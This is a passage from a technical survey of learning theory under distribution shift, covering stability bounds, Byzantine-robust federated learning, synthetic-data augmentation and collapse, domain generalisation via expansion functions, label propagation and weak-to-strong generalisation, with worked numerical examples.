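where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model's distribution from one fixed in advance, and C is a constant. The parity rule shows what this gains. Its β is 1, so no stability bound is useful, but it only ever returns one of two models, so the divergence is at most ln 2. However, the bound depends on how many models are possible. With N equally weighted models the divergence can reach ln N, and for a deterministic algorithm compared with a continuous distribution it is infinite. The loss must also change at a limited rate with both the model and the example.

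The test distribution here is the one the process converges to. The process need not be stationary, so early training examples may follow a different distribution. Abélès and colleagues independently obtained a bound of the same order in 2024. Their online learner receives its losses only after a delay, so it need not be stable, but they assume a stronger form of mixing.

### Examples from several sources

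Suppose the examples are independent but each z_i comes from its own distribution P_i. As with several training domains, the swap is valid if the fresh example replacing z_i is also drawn from P_i, so the expected gap between the empirical risk and the average of the risks R_{P_i}(A_S) is at most β. The 2002 bound also holds, because McDiarmid's inequality requires the examples to be independent but not identically distributed. Neither bound has a distance term, however much the P_i differ.

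If half of 1,000 labels come from a source where 10% are 1 and half from a source where 50% are, the algorithm predicts about 0.3. Its average risk is about 0.21, close to the empirical risk, but its risk is 0.13 on the first source and 0.29 on the second. With K equally represented sources, the risk on one source can be up to K times the average.

In federated learning, participants keep their own data and send only model updates to a central server. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where some participants are faulty or malicious. Each honest participant has m examples from its own distribution, and the test risk is the average over honest participants. The swap argument above then applies, so the expected gap is at most the stability of the whole system when one honest example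 changes.

But faulty participants can make that stability much worse. The server combines updates with a robust average, designed to limit the influence of any faulty ones, and honest participants add random noise to protect their data. For h honest participants, T steps of size η and convex, smooth losses, Boudou and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

β ≤ 2ηL²T·(1/(hm) + √κ·(1 + (σ/L)·√(1 + d/h))).

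Here κ measures how far faulty updates can move the robust average, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of parameters. More data per participant shrinks 1/(hm) but not √κ. With six honest participants and one faulty one, each holding 200 examples, the √κ term is hundreds of times larger than the 1/(hm) term, up to constants.

Boudou and colleagues also prove a lower bound by constructing an attack. The faulty participants watch the updates to find out whether a particular example is in an honest participant's data, and send harmful updates only if it is, so one example can have a large effect. Moderate noise helps the faulty participants because it makes honest updates vary more, which makes harmful ones harder to filter out. Enough noise hides whether the example is there, and the system becomes stable again. In experiments with seven participants, one of them faulty,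 the generalisation error of logistic regression rose and then fell as the noise increased.

### Adding generated examples

Generated examples combine both problems: they come from a different distribution, and they depend on the real examples that trained the generator. Zheng and colleagues consider n real examples from P and g artificial ones from a generator with distribution G, N = n + g in total, and judge the model on P. Once the real sample is fixed, the artificial examples are independent, which lets the proof treat the two parts separately. Up to constants and factors of log(1/δ), the gap is at most

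(g/N)·M·TV(P, G) + M/√N + β·(log N + n√g/N) + (n log n/N)·M·Γ,

where β is the stability of training on N examples. Γ is the most that the distribution of the whole artificial set can change, in total variation, when one real example changes. It measures the stability of the generator.

Only the distance term remains for large g, so by this bound augmentation gives a faster rate if TV(P, G) shrinks faster than the larger of β log n and 1/√n, the terms in the bound for real data alone. This condition is hard to meet. For generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to detect its output, Zheng and colleagues obtain a rate of (log n/n)^(1/4). With n = 50,000, this is about 0.12, compared with 0.0045 for 1/√n, ignoring constants. Both rates come from upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that augmentation does harm.

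The distance term appears because Zheng and colleagues compare the risk on P with the empirical risk on the combined training set. We can avoid it by treating the generator and the classifier as one algorithm whose only input is the real sample. Replacing a real example changes the artificial set's distribution by at most Γ, so this algorithm's β is at most β_N + MΓ, where β_N is the classifier's own stability on N examples. The ordinary swap then bounds the gap between the risk on P and the average loss on the real examples. A poor generator can still produce a poor classifier, but the loss on the real examples will then be high too.

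Earlier bounds for dependent data are less useful here. Those for mixing sequences require stationarity, which a switch from real to generated examples violates. Others use a graph that links dependent examples. But every generated example depends on every real one, and Zheng and colleagues show that this bound grows like √n when g is proportional to n.

Zheng and colleagues tested augmentation on CIFAR-10 with two GANs (cDCGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA) and a diffusion model (EDM), which generates an image by gradually removing noise. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of ResNet50, an image classifier. "Standard" means training with random crops and flips of the images, which they use to imitate a larger real data set.

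| Generator | Standard crops and flips | No generated images | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | no | 82.85 | 88.59 | 85.20 |
| cDCGAN | yes | 94.69 | 93.86 | 92.63 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | no | 82.85 | 92.29 | 91.61 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | yes | 94.69 | 95.04 | 94.28 |
| EDM | no | 82.85 | 95.29 | 96.64 |
| EDM | yes | 94.69 | 96.87 | 97.74 |

Generated images helped most when the classifier was overfitting badly. When training also used crops and flips, adding a million GAN images reduced accuracy, while EDM images still raised it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may learn the distribution faster than GANs, but they had no rate in terms of n to check this.

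*Beyond Real Data* (2025) proves a related bound that uses a Wasserstein distance. The weight on the synthetic data multiplies this distance, and the remaining weight multiplies a stability term, so more synthetic data reduces instability but increases bias. The bound holds only if the distance is small enough and the real sample is large enough.

### Training repeatedly on generated data

A stable training loop can still make a model much worse. Suppose a model estimates the frequency of 1s from 1,000 real labels, then repeatedly generates 1,000 labels with the estimated frequency and re-estimates it from them. The estimate drifts until, by chance, one generation is all 0s or all 1s, after which it never changes. If the first estimate was m, the loop ends at 1 with probability m. Replacing one real label changes both m and the final expected loss at any label by at most 0.001. The loop is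 therefore very stable, but the risk on P doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. The average loss on the original labels also doubles, so the generalisation gap stays small.

Keeping some real data prevents this. If each new estimate is a weighted average of the original estimate (10%) and the mean of 900 newly generated labels (90%), the drift adds only about 0.0004 to the expected risk, however long the loop runs.

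Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, study how to prevent such collapse through *recursive stability*, which applies stability to the whole loop instead of a single round of training. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) studies networks of generative models.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), the learner receives new inputs from the true distribution in every round. Each input is labelled by the previous model with probability α and by the true rule otherwise. The learner adds these examples to its earlier data. Suppose instead that it trained only on the newest examples. If the previous model has error e, then on average a share αe of the new labels are wrong, and the new model's expected error is at most its empirical risk plus β plus αe. If the empirical risk and β together never exceed 0.02, the expected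 error stays below 0.04 for α = 0.5 and below 0.2 for α = 0.9. For α = 1, the bound grows by 0.02 every round.

### A few labelled target examples

Stability can bound the target risk directly when the learner has some labelled examples from the target distribution Q. In *hypothesis transfer*, the learner starts from a model h trained on source data and fits a small target sample while staying close to h. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013) used stability to analyse this for regression. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists their bounds among the few that contain no distance between source and target.

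Let T be a sample of N i.i.d. examples from Q, independent of the data that trained h, and choose the f that minimises

R_T(f) + λ‖f − h‖².

This is ordinary regularised regression on the errors of h. For a convex loss with the constants L and κ of the earlier kernel bounds, β is at most L²κ²/(λN), whatever the quality of h. Training and test examples both come from Q, so swapping them is valid and the bound has no shift term. The objective is no higher at the chosen f than at h, where the penalty is zero. The expected target risk is therefore at most R_Q(h) + β, so transfer cannot do much worse on average than using the source model unchanged.

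A good source model also makes the gap smaller. For squared error, replacing an example moves the model by an amount proportional to the prediction errors on the old and new examples. Applying this to the swap shows that the expected gap is at most c times the expected target risk, where c = 4κ²/(λN). If c < 1, the gap is at most R_Q(h)·c/(1 − c), which is zero when the source model has no target risk. With κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and N = 200, this bound is a quarter of the source model's target risk, or 0.0025 if that risk is 0.01 and 0.1 if it is 0.4.

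A bad source model makes this bound looser and biases the result. In the changed label frequency example, suppose the learner has 20 target labels, half of which are 1 on average, and the lowest possible risk is 0.25. The table gives the expected target risk for a source model that predicts the old frequency and for one that happens to be right.

| Prediction of the source model | Source model alone | No pull (λ = 0) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
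|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.263 | 0.262 | 0.293 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.260 | 0.253 |

Twenty target labels remove most of the excess risk that remains after training on a million source labels. Regularising strongly towards the wrong source model restores some of that risk, which the learner can detect from its errors on the target sample.

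## Expansion functions for features on unseen domains

Target labels are often unavailable because the model will have to work on a kind of data that nobody has collected yet. In domain generalisation, for example, a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons (the observed domains) might also have to work on sketches. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) bases its guarantee on features, which are numbers that a model computes from its input. The paper assumes an *expansion function*, which limits how much more a feature can vary across all domains than across the observed ones. Chen and colleagues mention expansion functions alongside neighbourhood expansion, which is a separate assumption.

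### Variation, informativeness and expansion

The *variation* of a feature φ over a set of domains measures how much its distribution given the label differs between them:

V(φ) = the largest total variation distance, over all labels y and all pairs of domains, between the distributions of φ given y.

The *informativeness* of a feature φ measures how well it separates the labels. For each pair of different labels, the distance between the two distributions of φ is smallest in some domain, and informativeness is the average of these smallest distances over all pairs.

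An expansion function s is an increasing function with s(x) ≥ x and s(0) = 0 that tends to 0 as x does. Ye and colleagues call a problem *learnable* if there are an s and a threshold τ such that every feature whose informativeness on the observed domains is at least τ satisfies

V_all(φ) ≤ s(V_obs(φ)),

where V_obs is the variation over the observed domains and V_all the variation over all of them. The condition at zero does most of the work. If an informative feature does not vary at all across the observed domains, it must not vary in the unseen ones either. The threshold excludes features that carry little information about the label, since these may be constant across the observed domains and change completely elsewhere.

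Ye and colleagues work out the expansion function s for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The label is 1 for digits up to 4 and 0 for the rest, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped. In a domain with parameter c, a share c of the images with label 0 and a share 1 − c of those with label 1 are red. Suppose the observed domains have c = 0.1 and c = 0.2, and the only unseen domain has c = 0.9. For any feature, the distance between two domains is proportional to the difference in c. The largest difference is 0.1 among the observed domains and 0.8 among all of them, so s(x) = 8x.

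A classifier that predicts label 1 for red images is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the two observed domains, and 90% of the time in the unseen one. Colour is an informative feature with an observed variation of only 0.1, yet a classifier that relies on it fails in the unseen domain. A classifier that reads the digit's shape perfectly is wrong 25% of the time in every domain, so it does worse than the colour classifier in the observed domains but much better in the unseen one.

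If c were 0 in both observed domains and 1 in the unseen one, colour would have an observed variation of 0 and a total variation of 1. No expansion function allows this, so the problem would not be learnable.

### The upper bounds

The bounds limit the gap between a model's worst risk over all domains and its worst risk over the observed ones. This gap is a worst-case version of the shift term.

If all labels are equally common in every domain, as Ye and colleagues assume, the risk of a single-feature model in a domain is the average of its risks on the separate labels. Between two domains, the risk on one label differs by at most M times the total variation distance between the feature's distributions for that label. The risk gap between the domains is therefore at most M·V_all(φ), which is at most M·s(V_obs(φ)). For the colour classifier, this gives a bound of 0.8, while the true gap is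 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The bound depends heavily on the shape of s. For an observed variation of 0.04, s(x) = 2x gives a limit of 0.08, while s(x) = √x gives 0.2. Halving the observed variation halves the first limit to 0.04 but only reduces the second to about 0.14. The observed variation would have to fall to 0.0064 to bring the second limit down to 0.08.

Most models combine many features, and checking each feature separately can miss variation in their combinations. Suppose that, whatever the label, two features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. In one domain they are always equal, and in another they are always opposite. Neither feature varies between the domains, but their sum is never 0 in the first and always 0 in the second. Ye and colleagues therefore define the variation of a vector h of d features as the largest variation of any weighted sum of the features whose squared weights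 add up to 1. They define the informativeness of h as the smallest informativeness of any such sum.

Their stronger bound covers models that compute each class score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It also requires a loss that is a sum of separate terms, one for each class score, such as a truncated squared error. Each term depends on only one weighted sum, so the argument for a single feature applies to it directly. If each of the K terms lies between 0 and M/K, the proof gives

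gap ≤ M·s(V_obs(h)).

For a general model, Ye and colleagues need smoothness conditions as well. In every domain and for every label, the features must have a square-integrable density p with

∫ p(h)·|h|^α dh ≤ C₁ and ∫ |p̂(t)|·|t|^α dt ≤ C₂

for some α > 0, where p̂ is the characteristic function of the features, a Fourier transform of p. The first condition limits how often the features take extreme values, and the second limits how rapidly their density can fluctuate. The bound is then

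gap ≤ O(s(V_obs(h))^(α²/(α + d)²)),

where the hidden constant depends on d, α, M, C₁ and C₂. Both theorems require the problem to be learnable with τ equal to the informativeness of h.

The smaller exponent is the price of reconstructing a joint distribution from weighted sums, much as a CT scanner reconstructs a body from X-rays taken at different angles:

1. The gap is at most a constant times the difference between the joint densities of the features in an observed and an unseen domain.
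2. Beyond some distance r₁ from the origin, the first condition makes both densities contribute little. Above some frequency r₂, the second condition does the same for their Fourier transforms.
3. In the remaining region, weighted sums determine the difference, and each of them differs by at most s(V_obs(h)). Adding up these differences multiplies the error by about r₁^d·r₂^d.
4. Choosing r₁ and r₂ to balance the errors gives the exponent.

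If α = d, the exponent is 1/4, and even s(V_obs(h)) = 0.08 becomes 0.53 before it is multiplied by the constant. Ye and colleagues point out that α can be much larger than d for Gaussian features, which brings the exponent close to 1. But C₁ grows quickly with α. The networks they tested have 2,048 features. If these are independent standard normals and α = 2,048, the constant in their proof exceeds 10^1,600. The general theorem therefore mainly shows that the gap vanishes as the variation does.

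### The lower bound

Ye and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, the gap is at least a constant times s(V_obs(h)). Their example has two labels, 1 and −1, and two features with unit variance. The first feature's mean is √2 times the label in every domain. The second feature's mean is the label times a number that varies by domain, for example 1 or −1 in the observed domains and 2 or −2 in the unseen ones.

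A classifier that weights the features 0.8 and 0.6 is wrong about 30% of the time in its worst observed domain and 53% of the time in its worst unseen one. A classifier that uses only the first feature is wrong 8% of the time in every domain. As a classifier puts more weight on the second feature, its variation across the observed domains increases. The gap between its worst observed and worst unseen error also increases, within the range the theorem covers.

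Both bounds depend on s because s limits how far a feature's distribution can move in an unseen domain. The upper bound follows because a classifier's risk cannot change much unless the distribution of its features changes. In the example for the lower bound, the features in the unseen domains shift as far as s allows, in the direction that causes the most errors.

The lower bound does not fully match the upper bounds. It is for classification error and measures variation with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, whereas the upper bounds use total variation. It also requires s to have a finite slope at zero, so it covers 2x but not √x. Finally, it shows only that some learnable problem has a large gap. If all domains are identical, for example, 2x is still a valid expansion function, but the gap is zero.

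### Choosing a model by its variation

Since a low observed variation limits the gap, Ye and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the highest value of

validation accuracy − r₀·variation.

They estimate the variation of each feature separately and average the results, which is easier than searching for the worst weighted sum. The right value of r₀ depends on s, which is unknown, so they instead use the standard deviation of accuracy divided by that of variation, across all candidate models whose accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best. This ratio puts accuracy and variation on the same scale, but it depends more on which models are candidates than on the unseen domains.

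On the coloured digits, the colour classifier has an average accuracy of 85% and a variation of 0.1. The shape classifier has an accuracy of 75% and a variation of 0. If they are the only two candidates, r₀ is 1 and they tie. To predict the colour classifier's 10% accuracy in the unseen domain, r₀ would have to be 7.5.

The penalty can also help when a model has good average accuracy but does poorly in some domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares two models. The first has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and the second has an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the other half. Training on the pooled data favours the second model because its average error is 0.25, although its worst-domain error is higher. If the second model used a single feature, that feature's variation would have to be at least 0.5, so a moderate r₀ would make training favour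 the first model instead.

Ye and colleagues tested the rule on three image benchmarks with four domains each. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. They treated each domain in turn as unseen, trained 200 networks on the other three with five algorithms and various settings, and selected one network with each rule. The network selected with the new rule was better in nine of the twelve cases, the same in two and worse in one. More than half of the total gain came from the two cases in which artworks were the unseen domain. The results table has no error bars.

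### Later evaluations

The table below compares the results of Ye and colleagues with some later ones from *HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024), which tests many training methods with models selected in the ordinary way, by accuracy on the observed domains. "Pooled training" minimises the average loss on all observed domains together, and CORAL also aligns the features of different domains. All figures are accuracies on unseen domains, in percent.

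| Benchmark | Ye and colleagues, selected by accuracy | Ye and colleagues, selected by accuracy and variation | Pooled training | CORAL | HYPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91 | 86.57 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| OfficeHome | 67.09 | 68.09 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| VLCS | 75.69 | 76.32 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 78.2 |

On all three benchmarks, pooled training did better than the networks that Ye and colleagues selected by accuracy alone, so their baseline was fairly weak. Pooled training also beat the networks selected by the new rule on VLCS, and CORAL beat them on both OfficeHome and VLCS. The new rule looks best on PACS, but the results by domain in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) show pooled training slightly ahead there on photographs and sketches. These comparisons are rough because the training settings differed. A proper test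 would apply both selection rules to the same new set of models.

Other studies have also found that pooled training is a strong baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites several, including one from 2025 in which better-tuned pooled training outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed, a standard collection of these benchmarks.

HYPO gives some support to the idea of reducing variation. Its loss function pulls the features of each image towards a single prototype for its class, shared across all domains, and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Bai and colleagues prove that minimising this loss limits the observed variation, and their average accuracy across the three benchmarks is 79.3%, compared with 76.9% for pooled training. However, their informal version of the theorem by Ye and colleagues leaves out s, which suggests that the observed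 variation alone controls the gap. That holds only if s(x) is at most a constant times x near zero.

Selecting models with source data alone may bring only limited gains. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose among the saved versions of a network from a single training run. Their rule keeps the versions within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy and picks the one with the most reliable probabilities. Over 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, this improved the quality of the predicted probabilities but raised average target accuracy by only 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Their rule does not use variation, so these results are only indirect evidence about the rule that Ye and colleagues propose.

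### Why the training domains cannot reveal s

The guarantee depends on an expansion function s that describes unseen domains, so estimating s by holding out one observed domain may give a wrong result. Suppose the observed coloured digits have c = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Without the last domain, the colour feature varies by 0.1. Adding that domain back doubles the variation to 0.2, which suggests s(x) = 2x. The variation over all domains should then be at most 0.4, but if an unseen domain has c = 0.9, the true variation is 0.8.

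Liu and colleagues prove that the problem affects every selection rule based on source data. If two versions of a network disagree on some input, the target might consist entirely of that input, and either version's prediction might be the correct label. The source data are the same in both cases, so no rule can always choose the better version. An expansion function may exclude one of the cases, but we cannot tell from the source data whether it does.

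To see whether such functions exist in practice, Ye and colleagues plotted about two million features from networks trained on OfficeHome. They used data from all four domains, which a learner facing unseen domains would not have. With τ = 0 they found no expansion function, because some uninformative features hardly varied across the observed domains but varied a lot across all four. With τ of 0.15 or more, they could draw a curve above all the remaining features. Higher thresholds gave flatter curves, but features informative enough to pass them may also vary more.

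The plots also reveal a problem for the theorems, which require a threshold τ as low as the informativeness of the least informative weighted sum of features. If the classes differ only in the means of their features, then with 2,048 features and far fewer classes, some weighted sum has the same mean for every class and therefore zero informativeness. The theorems then require an expansion function for τ = 0, but none exists for the OfficeHome features. The linear bound can avoid this problem because its proof uses only the weighted sums that the model turns into class scores.

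### Can stability supply the finite-sample term?

The bounds use true risks and true variations, but a learner has only samples. Ye and colleagues leave the link between the true quantities and the samples to future work. Uniform stability can supply part of that link, though their paper does not include the derivation.

Suppose there are J observed domains with N independent examples each, and an algorithm trains on all of them with uniform stability β. As before, the swap is valid within each domain, so the expected gap between that domain's risk and its empirical risk is at most β. Replacing an example from the domain changes this gap by at most 2β + M/N, and replacing one from another domain changes it by at most 2β. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to each domain with failure probability δ/J, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every observed risk exceeds its empirical risk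 by at most

β + √((ln(J/δ)/2)·(N(2β + M/N)² + 4(J − 1)Nβ²)).

With three domains of 10,000 examples, M = 1, β = 1/30,000 and δ = 1%, this is about 0.032. The linear bound holds for every model, including the trained one, so the worst risk over all domains is at most the worst observed empirical risk plus 0.032 + s(V_obs(h)). If V_obs(h) is 0.04, the last two terms total 0.112 for s(x) = 2x and 0.232 for s(x) = √x. However, for deep networks like those in the benchmarks, β is usually too large for the bound to be useful.

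Stability does not bound the other missing quantity, the variation V_obs(h), because β limits changes in the loss but not in the features. A feature with zero weight in every class score could change completely without affecting any loss, but V_obs(h) still includes it. Estimating V_obs(h) on the training data is also risky, since training may have made the variation look smaller than it is.

Separate validation data avoid this bias but introduce noise. With 1,000 values of a feature from each of two domains, sorted into 20 equally likely bins, the measured total variation will be about 0.08 on average even if the true distributions are identical. That is twice the variation of 0.04 in the example.

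Validation data can also bound the risk term, without assuming stability. Liu and colleagues prove such a bound for their selection rule by applying Hoeffding's inequality to all saved versions at once. With three domains, 500 validation images in each and 51 saved versions, the true source accuracy of the chosen version is, with 95% confidence, at most 10.6 percentage points below that of the best version. The bound gives no guarantee for unseen domains.

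### One shared feature map

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that a single unknown map from inputs to features connects one source distribution to one target distribution. This assumption replaces the limit on the variation of every informative feature. They use a few target labels to find the map.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues require that this map keep the information needed to classify source examples, with a margin between the classes. It must also place every target example close to some source example, and nearby source and target examples must have the same best label. A learner who knew the map could classify each target example by the labels of its nearest source neighbours in feature space. With enough source data, the learner's error would approach the lowest possible on the target. P and Q do not have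 to overlap in the original inputs, so the method can work even when the density ratio is infinite.

The difficulty is finding the right map among the candidates. If every map that classifies the source well is suitable, labelled source data are enough. If some unsuitable maps also classify the source well but place target examples far from source examples, unlabelled target data can exclude them. If an unsuitable map classifies the source well and places target examples close to source examples, the learner needs target labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that without them, any learner will fail under some target labelling that satisfies their assumption.

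Suppose colour and shape both predict the coloured digits' labels perfectly on the source, but the colours are reversed on the target. The colour and shape maps both pass the first two tests, but a single labelled target image is enough to reject colour.

In general, the learner builds a nearest-neighbour classifier from the source data for each candidate map, and chooses the one with the fewest errors on m labelled target examples. To come within ε of the lowest possible target error with probability 1 − δ, Bhattacharjee and colleagues need enough source data and an m of order

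(D·log(n + D) + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here D is the *distance dimension*, which measures how many ways the candidate maps can compare distances between pairs of examples. For maps that keep k of q coordinates, D is at most k·log q.

The proof uses uniform convergence over the candidate maps, not stability. If there are finitely many maps, a simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality. For example, there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 coordinates out of 100, and about 4,400 target labels are enough to choose, with 95% confidence, a classifier whose target error is within 0.1 of the best among them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a rate of m^(−1/(1 + q)) for learning from target labels alone without such an assumption. Ignoring constants, an excess error of 0.1 at that rate would require about 10^101 labels when q = 100.

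## Neighbourhood expansion and label propagation

Neighbourhood expansion is the geometric assumption that every small set of inputs has a clearly larger set of neighbours. If neighbours also tend to have the same label, a learner can spread labels from source inputs to unlabelled target inputs, even where P and Q do not overlap. This assumption is unrelated to expansion functions, which limit how features vary between domains.

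### Groups with a source part and a target part

In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) study a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They divide the inputs into groups, or subpopulations, each with a single true label. A class can contain many groups, and each group has a source part and a target part. For example, one group of dog pictures might show poodles eating dog food in the source and labradors eating meat in the target.

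The learner first trains a classifier, the *teacher*, on the source labels. On the source inputs in each group, the teacher must give the right label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ, though it may be wrong on every target input. If it is right on 60% of a group's source inputs and gives no single wrong label to more than 10%, the margin is at least 0.5. Cai and colleagues also assume that no group is more than r times as common in the target as in the source, so every group that appears in the target also appears in the source.

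Let B(x) be the set of inputs that small changes to x can produce, such as crops of a photograph. Two inputs x and x′ in the same group are neighbours if B(x) and B(x′) overlap. The neighbourhood N(A) of a set A contains all the neighbours of the members of A. The choice of B(x) specifies for the learner which changes do not affect the label. For the coloured digits, B(x) could include the same digit in the other colour. A classifier that relies on colour would then give every image a different label from its recoloured neighbour.

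### Two definitions of expansion

Probabilities here refer to an equal mixture of P and Q.

- *(a, c)-multiplicative expansion*, with c > 1: within each group, every set A of probability at most a has a neighbourhood of probability at least min(c·Pr(A), 1).
- *(q, ξ)-constant expansion*: every set A that has total probability at least q and fills at most half of each group has a neighbourhood of probability at least Pr(A) + min(ξ, Pr(A)).

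Constant expansion is more forgiving, because sets with probability below q may be completely isolated.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) introduced the multiplicative version in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* and applied it to whole classes. In one of their examples, each class follows a normal distribution in d dimensions with standard deviation 1/√d in every direction, and inputs are neighbours if they are at most 1/√d apart. The half of a class on one side of a plane through its centre has probability 0.5. Its neighbourhood extends one standard deviation past the plane and has probability 0.84, which is 1.68 times as much. Half-spaces expand the least of all sets with a given probability, so the class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion.

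### How the labels spread

Cai and colleagues choose the classifier g that solves

minimise Pr_P[g(x) ≠ teacher(x)] subject to R_B(g) ≤ μ.

Here R_B(g) is the inconsistency of g, the probability that some change in B(x) alters the label that g gives to x. Training g to keep it low is called *consistency regularisation*. Cai and colleagues assume that the class of classifiers contains the true labelling, and that its inconsistency is also below μ. The proof then has four steps:

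1. Call an input robust if g gives the same label to everything in B(x). Two robust neighbours must have the same label, because some input belongs to both of their sets.
2. Find the label that g gives most often to the robust inputs of each group, and let A contain the robust inputs with any other label. With two classes, A fills at most half of each group. Its neighbours outside A cannot be robust, so their probability is at most μ. For c up to 2, expansion makes their probability at least (c − 1)·Pr(A). Hence Pr(A) ≤ μ/(c − 1), which leaves no room for a large set of wrongly labelled inputs that agree with their neighbours.
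3. With more classes, A may fill more than half of a group, so the proof splits it into two pieces, which doubles the limit. Adding the inputs that are not robust brings the total probability of minority labels to at most C = μ·(c + 1)/(c − 1).
4. The majority label could still be wrong for a whole group. But g would then disagree with the teacher on about γ more of that group's source part than the true labelling does. Since g disagrees with the teacher no more than the true labelling does overall, such groups have source probability at most 2C/γ and target probability at most 2rC/γ.

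Under (1/2, c)-expansion, Cai and colleagues obtain

R_Q(g) ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3)·8rμ/γ,

where the loss counts errors. The constant is generous, as careful bookkeeping in the last step reduces the 8 to 2.

With μ = 0.001, r = 2 and γ = 0.5, the published bound is 0.096 for c = 2 and 0.67 for c = 1.1. At c = 1.05 it exceeds 1, so it is vacuous. Raising c above 2 does not improve the bound, because the first factor never falls below 3.

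The bound grows without limit as c approaches 1 because the source and target parts of a group may then have very few neighbours between them. Suppose a group's source inputs form one cluster, its target inputs form another, and the only neighbours between them are a few inputs with probability 0.0005. A classifier can mislabel the whole target cluster and be inconsistent only on these few inputs, which is within the limit μ = 0.001. This is the earlier problem of two labellings that fit the source data equally well. Expansion with c = 1.5 rules it out. If the group is equally common in source and target and the two parts do not overlap, at least half of the source part must then neighbour the target part.

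Under (q, μ)-constant expansion, the proof gives a bound of (2·max(q, μ) + μ)·8r/γ. Cai and colleagues state this bound with an extra factor of μ, but that factor does not follow from their lemmas and does not appear in their finite-sample version.

Neither bound depends on the teacher's accuracy on the target, whereas the one by Wei and colleagues does. In their version, the student learns from the teacher's labels on target inputs, known as *pseudolabels*. At most a third of these may be wrong in any class, and c must exceed 3. The student's error is then at most

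2/(c − 1)·(teacher's target error) + 2cμ/(c − 1).

With c = 6 and a teacher that errs on 10% of every class, this is 4% plus 2.4μ.

Cai and colleagues also allow a third, unlabelled data set to connect the source and the target. Expansion then has to hold only on that data set's distribution, which must cover the other two. This could help when a group's source and target parts are far apart but other unlabelled data fill the space between them.

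### Experiments on unseen subclasses

Cai and colleagues tested the idea on ENTITY-30, a photograph dataset whose broad classes contain different subclasses in the source and target. They used FixMatch, which trains a network to give a heavily distorted image the same label as a lightly distorted version. They compared it with DANN and MDD, which make the source and target features similarly distributed. All the networks started from features learned by SwAV, a method for learning from unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

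| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 91.91 | 56.73 |
| DANN | 92.81 | 61.03 |
| MDD | 92.67 | 63.95 |
| FixMatch | 90.87 | 72.60 |

FixMatch lost about a point on the source and gained almost 16 on the target. Adding FixMatch to MDD helped much less on two older benchmarks where the domains differ mainly in style, raising average accuracy from 89.16% to 89.84% on Office-31 and from 68.0% to 69.6% on OfficeHome.

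The large gain depends partly on a weak baseline. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, also ran SwAV and FixMatch on ENTITY-30. Their final accuracy was similar, at 72.00%, but SwAV features with source labels alone reached 66.01%, so FixMatch added only 6 points. Across eight benchmarks, it added 5.2 points on average. The two papers used different training settings. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the images satisfy the expansion assumption, since FixMatch could help for other reasons.

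### Strong students and weak teachers

Similar assumptions appear in the theory of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms its teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a teacher that labels some inputs and abstains on the rest. The labelled and unlabelled inputs do not overlap, so importance weighting cannot correct for the difference between their distributions.

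They tested their theory on film reviews. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible" and negative if it occurs less often. Otherwise, it abstains. The student is a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model. The neighbours of a review are its paraphrases.

Among the negative reviews that the teacher labels, let α be the share it labels wrongly, e the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher, and b the share of the wrong labels that the student corrects. With two classes, the student's true error is e + α − 2αb. Expansion gives a lower limit on b. Here it means that the neighbours of any share u of the correctly labelled reviews include at least a share cu of the wrongly labelled ones, where c can be below 1. If the student gives all paraphrases of a review the same label, then whenever it labels a review correctly, it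 also labels that review's neighbours correctly.

For these reviews, α was 0.11, e was 0.12 and the measured c was 0.848. The student must then correct at least 82% of the wrong labels, which limits its error to 5%. Its error was 4%, well below the teacher's 11%. For positive reviews, c was only 0.497 and the bound was 37%. The student's error was 35%, slightly worse than the teacher's 33%. On the reviews without teacher labels, the student's errors were 16% and 29%, against bounds of 37% and 33%.

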